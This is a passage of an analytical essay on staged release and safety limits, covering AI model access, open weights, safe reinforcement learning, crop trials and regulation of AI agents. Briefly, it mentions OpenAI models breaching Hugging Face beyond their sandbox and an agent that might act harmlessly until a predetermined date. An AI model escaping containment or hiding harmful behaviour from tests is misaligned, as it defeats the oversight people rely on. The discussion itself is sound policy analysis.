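Early access to a model can be a commercial advantage, and a government helped decide who got early access to GPT-5.6. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Arrived with a New Kind of Release Gate*, raises the question of who gets powerful models first. A company without early access may lose business to one that has it, despite doing nothing wrong. Officials could also favour firms they like.

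The usual defence of staged release is that the restriction is temporary and that somebody has to go first. This is persuasive when the developer publishes its criteria and states what would end the restriction. It is weaker when access depends on private approval, because an applicant who is refused can't tell whether the reason was safety.

Security researchers object that if developers withhold cyber functions, people who defend hospitals or small software projects can't use them to find weaknesses in their own systems, while attackers may have other tools. Early results from GPT-6 Cyber suggest that this loss is considerable. OpenAI says its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as highly severe. The model also helped them develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in Linux, an operating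 system that runs much of the internet.

But the same figures support the restriction. An attacker could have used those 588 flaws before anyone fixed them. Giving the model to vetted researchers first lets them report flaws to the software's maintainers, as OpenAI did with 304 critical Linux findings and proposed patches. A short delay before wider access is therefore reasonable if maintainers get help during it. If vetting admits only large security firms, volunteers who maintain widely used software will receive more reports of flaws without better tools for fixing them.

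### Rivals who do not wait

A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to one that continues, and the public then faces much the same risk from a less careful company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This protects OpenAI's competitive position, but it also means that one careless developer could lead another to relax its safety requirements.

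A pause can still be worthwhile because it prevents the harm the paused model would have done, whatever rivals do. Hugging Face would have benefited from an earlier pause. Rivals may also pause in response. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi argued that Anthropic was far enough ahead to hold back its own next large models. But the commercial pressure to release is strong. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic was due to go public.

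Shared rules would reduce what a developer loses by waiting. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that OpenAI has also called for common capability thresholds, which developers could pass only after proving that their safeguards are adequate. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the threshold or how to pass the check, so it does not yet bind anyone. It would also need to cover developers who never agreed to it.

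### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because the model ran on its own servers, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them once people have downloaded them. If someone discovers a fault at a later stage, it remains in every downloaded copy because the developer cannot restore an earlier version.

Publishing weights has benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. Outsiders can examine the model without the developer's permission, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 partly to help researchers detect its text. OpenAI also pointed out that determined people can reproduce a withheld model. This argument is strongest when similar models are already available, as they were by November 2019, and much weaker for a model well ahead of the rest.

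A developer could offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights only after a long record without serious harm. That record would not cover versions that other people fine-tune, because it would come only from the hosted version with its safeguards and monitoring in place. The Middlebury researchers needed only GPT-2's weights and some extremist texts to produce a fine-tuned version.

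## How physical limits differ from limits set by regulators

A developer can tighten its release rules at any time, but it can't recall model weights that other people have already downloaded. The release rules are a regulatory constraint, and being unable to recall the weights is a physical one.

People discover physical limits, which hold whether or not anyone enforces them. The antibody in the London drug trial would have bound to the volunteers' T cells under any protocol. Better evidence could have corrected the investigators' expectations, but nothing they decided could have changed how the cells reacted. A regulatory limit requires a regulator to choose it, check that people comply and act when they don't. The regulator can also loosen it as evidence grows.

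A regulatory constraint also depends on honest reporting. Suppose a regulator lets a trial grow after 300 exposures without a reported harm. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 1% if the investigators report every harm, 2% if they report half, and 10% if they report one in ten. California's regulators faced this problem when Cruise left the dragging out of its reports.

Regulators can sometimes replace a rule with a physical barrier. A rule against connecting a model to the internet needs constant checking while the model's computer has network hardware, but much less once engineers remove that hardware. Agricultural scientists similarly run experiments in mesocosms, which are enclosed sections of an ecosystem. Someone still has to decide to build the barrier and then maintain it.

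### Limits that combine a fact and a decision

Most safety limits have a physical part and a chosen part. In the earlier example of a cancer drug with five doses, the rate of serious reactions at each dose is physical, but oncologists choose what rate to tolerate. Those who tolerate 30% will choose the fourth dose, and those who tolerate 20% will choose the third.

In robotics, researchers commonly call a state unsafe when it is physically undesirable, as Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) note in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models*. Someone still has to choose the safety margin. In SafeOpt, the slope bound *L* describes the machine, but the engineer chooses the threshold *h*. A driverless car that can see 50 metres ahead on a wet road can stop within that distance at about 40 mph, but a regulator who wants ten metres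 to spare would set the limit at about 36 mph.

A regulator under pressure can shorten the wait between stages, but toxicity will still take just as long to appear, so treating the physical part of a limit as negotiable is a mistake. It is also a mistake to treat a chosen limit as if it were fixed, as the company did in Rennes when it kept to its planned doses despite the human data.

### Why legal limits are harder to build into a learner

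In *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, Ashton (2021) sorts laws by what a learner would need in order to obey them. Ashton writes as a computer scientist, not a lawyer, and doesn't claim the list is complete.

| What the law bans | Example | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Being in a state | Driving above 30 mph in a town | The current state, and perhaps a forecast |
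| Causing a state | Creating or contributing to a disorderly financial market | A record of past states and actions, and a model of what its own actions cause |
| A sequence of actions | Careless driving | A memory of its own actions |
| Acts that risk future harm | Attempted murder | A memory of its actions, and a forecast of where its policy will lead |
| Acts done with a certain intent | Placing market orders with the intent to cancel them | A forecast of its own behaviour, and a definition of what it intends |

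Some laws combine these types. The offence of causing death by careless driving, for example, covers both how someone acted and what resulted.

Research on safe learning has concentrated on rules that ban a state however it comes about, because these suit many physical dangers. A drone banned from being near a volcano breaks the rule whether it flew there or the wind blew it there. The cause does matter when a rule bans causing a state. If a trading algorithm is banned from causing a disorderly market and the market becomes disorderly, it has to work out what would have happened without its own trades. Operators have a similar difficulty in shadow mode, where they have to estimate what would have happened if the system had acted.

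Bans on sequences of actions conflict with the usual assumption that the present state contains everything the learner needs. Designers can add a yes-or-no marker to the state for each forbidden sequence, but each marker doubles the number of states. Twenty markers multiply the number of states by about a million, which would make planning in a model like Åslund and Lomuscio's much slower.

Intent is harder still, because two traders may place and cancel identical orders, one to mislead the market and the other because the price moved. Under Ashton's working definition, an agent directly intends a result if its action foreseeably causes that result and the agent wants it. A learner's estimates of the value of different states give some evidence of what it wants. But many learners have no model of the future, so they expect no particular result. A court could instead ask whether an outside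 observer would have foreseen the outcome. This objective test would also prevent an inaccurate model of the world from excusing an illegal policy.

Åslund and Lomuscio's formal rules treat a state as equally unsafe no matter who caused it, so they mainly cover the simplest of Ashton's types. According to Ashton, researchers had extended this kind of formal language to causes by 2021, but apparently not to intent. Laws also conflict and have exceptions. For example, a driver normally may not cross a solid central line, but may do so to pass a stationary vehicle if it is safe.

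So counting injuries isn't enough in a staged trial. A trading algorithm could complete 300 trades without a loss while breaking the law on every one. Somebody who can recognise the offence has to examine the records before the trial grows.

### Looser limits in training than in use

Institutions can choose different limits for training and for use. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) describes learners that train under looser limits than they must obey later. In the paper's example, rescue workers can spend at most three minutes in freezing water. They first practise in warmer water with a limit of 15 minutes, which gradually falls to three.

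Looser limits can help because a learner under strict limits may never find a good policy. In one small simulated world, the learner had to cross at least five squares of river to reach its goal but could spend at most five steps in the water. Two standard algorithms trained under this limit stayed where they started. Both found the crossing when the limit began higher and fell gradually to five.

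The method can also make results worse. In another layout, the final limit was one river square and a dry route led around the water. Both algorithms found the dry route when the final limit applied from the start, but when the limit fell steadily, they settled on policies that broke the final limit. Shperberg and colleagues then lowered the limit only after the learner's behaviour had settled within the current one, and added random exploration if the learner was stuck above the current limit. Both algorithms then found the dry route.

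They also tested this adaptive schedule on a simulated wheeled robot in three tasks, with looser limits for the first 95% of ten million steps. With one algorithm, the looser limits raised the final reward by 40% to 900%, and the robot stayed within the strict limit at the end. With the other, they raised the reward by 15% to 80%, but the robot broke the limit whether or not it had trained with looser ones.

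An operator can calculate the extra exposure in advance. If the limit falls steadily from *d*ₜ in training to *d* in use over *B* episodes, the expected total cost is at most

*B*(*d*ₜ + *d*)/2, plus an allowance for overshooting the limit.

This bound applies to an algorithm that overshoots by at most a known amount at each update. For 100 practice sessions that start at 15 minutes and end at three, the first term is 900 minutes in the water, compared with 300 if the strict limit applied throughout. An operator willing to accept 600 minutes would have to start at nine minutes.

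A bound on the total works for wear on a machine, which accumulates gradually, but not where one breach can kill. Fifteen minutes in freezing water would be fatal in the first session. The rescue workers can use the looser limit because the warmer water is physically less dangerous. Shperberg and colleagues accept that strict limits remain necessary where safety is critical, and propose looser ones only where training itself is safe or an accurate simulator exists.

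Developers therefore need evidence that training is less dangerous. The looser limits on the OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face would have been reasonable only if the sandbox had contained them.

When training takes place in the real world, it is usually better to start with strict limits and loosen them. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) compares the learner to a trainee pilot. Some manoeuvres that a trained pilot performs are unsafe for a beginner, so the range of permitted actions grows with the learner's knowledge. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) varies the safety budget during training to reduce violations. This approach needs more data because the learner in effect has to learn a series of safe policies.

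### The step-by-step rule for modified crops

Genetically modified crops don't learn, but they can reproduce and spread, so a trial may grow after the experimenters have stopped planting. The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) applies staged scaling to the release of modified organisms. Its preamble states a "step by step" principle: containment may fall and the scale of release may rise only if evaluation of the earlier steps indicates that the next is safe enough to take. The main requirements are:

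- Before an experimental release, the applicant must submit a risk assessment, a monitoring plan and an emergency plan. The national authority has 90 days to respond, not counting time spent waiting for more information, and the release can begin only with its written consent.
- The applicant must report the results. If new information suggests a greater risk, the authority can change, suspend or end the release.
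- Before anyone sells the organism, it should pass field tests in the ecosystems it could affect. Consent to sell it lasts at most ten years before renewal.
- After enough experience with certain organisms in certain ecosystems, authorities can agree on a lighter procedure.

The directive thus allows regulatory limits to loosen as evidence grows, and leaves the authorities to judge how much larger each release may be. This flexibility is sensible because a crop with no wild relatives nearby poses a different risk from one that can cross with weeds. However, an authority can't rely on stopping a release that goes wrong because, as the preamble warns, the effects may be irreversible.

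Britain's experience shows how hard it is to design a suitable trial. *Regulatory Experiments* (Lezaun and Millo, 2005) describes the farm-scale trials that the British government set up in 1998. On several dozen farms, farmers planted half a field with oilseed rape, beet or maize modified to tolerate herbicide, and the other half with a conventional variety. Researchers compared the weeds and invertebrates in the two halves. The modified rape and beet seemed to harm some of these populations, while the modified maize appeared to do less harm than ordinary maize. The government authorised the maize with restrictions and refused the other two.

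Lezaun and Millo call the difference between a trial and the outside world the "experimental gap". In these trials, farmers had treated the conventional maize with atrazine, a harsh herbicide that the European Union was phasing out, so critics argued that the comparison would soon be out of date. The trials also didn't measure gene flow, the spread of modified genes to other plants. They gave useful evidence about farming methods but little about this spread, which might be impossible to reverse.

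### Widening the limits on AI agents

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a similar rule for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions. The rule limits how many actions an agent may take before a human intervenes. Regulators would allow sequences of *T* actions once there is enough evidence that sequences of up to *T* − 1 carry very low risk. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

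The rule has a practical advantage over many safe learning methods because it doesn't require anyone to list the world's dangerous states. An agent's actions are much easier to record. Osogami is mainly concerned with risks such as human extinction, where nobody knows which states to watch for.

But testing every short sequence would be impossible. With 100 permitted actions, there are ten billion sequences of five, so the evidence would have to come from a sample. If 300 sampled runs do no harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the chance of harm per run, which is far too high for a catastrophe. Osogami also warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a predetermined date, which tests of shorter sequences would not reveal.

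The rule would also be slow. Raising the limit from 10 actions to 1,000 by one action per month would take more than 80 years. Raising it by 10% per month would take about four years, but each increase would then rely on a larger extrapolation. Osogami wants to slow the growth of autonomy, and suggests counting only actions with tangible effects outside the agent. The proposal is a reasonable starting point for agents with a short list of permitted actions, but it is weaker for agents that can run arbitrary code, because one permitted action can contain many others.

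### The cases compared

In the table, the unit of exposure is what operators count when they enlarge a trial.

| Case | Baseline | Unit of exposure | Waiting time | Spillover | Reversibility | Who opens the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Åslund and Lomuscio's model | Policy assumed safe | Cell | Set by the regulator | None, by assumption | Assumed for convergence | Shield, under the regulator's rule |
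| Robots | Known safe setting or recovery policy | Setting or policy tried on a machine | Seconds to minutes | Usually little | Repairs possible, injuries may last | Engineer or algorithm |
| First drug trials | Placebo or standard treatment | Person at a given dose | Hours to weeks | Almost none | Dosing can stop, harm may last | Sponsor and investigator, under an approved plan |
| Learning treatments | Fixed or random treatment | Person using the policy | Hours for insulin, longer for habits | Through pooled learning | Policy yes, injury perhaps not | Trial team, or device regulator |
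| Recommenders | Previous ranking | User | Hours to months | Through friends and creators | Policy yes, effects not always | Company |
| Driverless cars | Safety driver | Car or mile driven | Seconds for a crash, months for a crash rate | Blocked streets | Software yes, injuries often not | State agencies |
| Language models | Previous model | User, or task in training | Minutes to months | Attacks on outsiders | Hosted model yes, published weights no | Mostly the developer |
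| Modified crops | Conventional variety | Field | A growing season or longer | Pollen and seed | Perhaps not | National authority |

Reversibility matters most, because scaling up in stages assumes that operators can stop. If a driverless car injures someone, they may be able to withdraw its policy, but they can't undo the injury. After releasing model weights or modified crops, they may not even be able to end the exposure. If a modified plant started in ten fields and doubled its area each season, it would cover the equivalent of more than 10,000 fields after ten seasons without being planted again. The last gate before such a release should therefore require much stronger evidence than a gate before a reversible step.

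Spillover also makes small stages less informative. One volunteer's reaction to a drug is almost no evidence about harm to people who never took it, but there is usually no such harm. A small test of a recommender can miss most of its eventual effect, because friends and writers respond only when enough people have the new version.

The third difference is whether the people who open the gate can keep up with the evidence. Lezaun and Millo describe a pilot for stock options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. In 1972, the US Securities and Exchange Commission allowed a new exchange to trade 16 types of option, provided the commission approved every change of procedure in advance. Trading grew so fast that the commission could no longer collect and analyse the information properly, so it stopped allowing new options. It was right to treat its own capacity as a limit.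 A company that opens its own gates usually sees the data sooner, but it also has more to gain from continuing.

### Are regulatory limits arbitrary?

Many of the exact numbers in regulatory limits are arbitrary. For example, nothing about roads makes 50,000 miles the correct distance for a test. Osogami makes the same criticism of the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. He also argues that this measure misses agents that gain much of their ability from computation during use. This objection is more serious because a different number wouldn't fix the problem.

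But a limit chosen by a regulator need not be arbitrary. In the earlier example, a car as safe as a human driver had an 82% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and one five times as dangerous had a 37% chance. Raising the requirement to 250,000 miles would cut the dangerous car's chance to less than 1%, but would also cut the safe car's to 37%. The regulator has to decide how many safe cars to delay in order to stop a dangerous one, because measuring these percentages can't determine which mistake is worse.

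Measurement also can't determine who should bear the risk. Suppose a new fleet would injure two pedestrians a year who would otherwise have been safe, and prevent five injuries to passengers. Total injuries would fall by three, but that doesn't make it fair to endanger the pedestrians. Investigators routinely make such judgments in drug trials. They may accept a 30% rate of serious reactions among patients with advanced cancer, yet stop a trial in healthy volunteers after one serious reaction, because the patients may benefit from the drug and the volunteers won't.

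Regulators may not need to set every limit, because a volunteer who understands a risk can accept it. Pedestrians and the owners of neighbouring fields usually do not get to make that choice, so an institution has to decide for them. The case for a public regulator is strongest in these cases, because the people at risk have little influence over a tolerance that a company sets for itself.

A regulator's decision can be unfair. Excluding pregnant patients from a trial protects them during the trial, but it can leave their doctors without evidence later. Critics of the British crop trials objected that the government was "hiding behind a set of scientific experiments to avoid the debate". They were partly right, because counting weeds could not settle whether the public should accept modified crops. But the three crops had different effects in the trials, which gave the government a reason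 to decide on each one separately.
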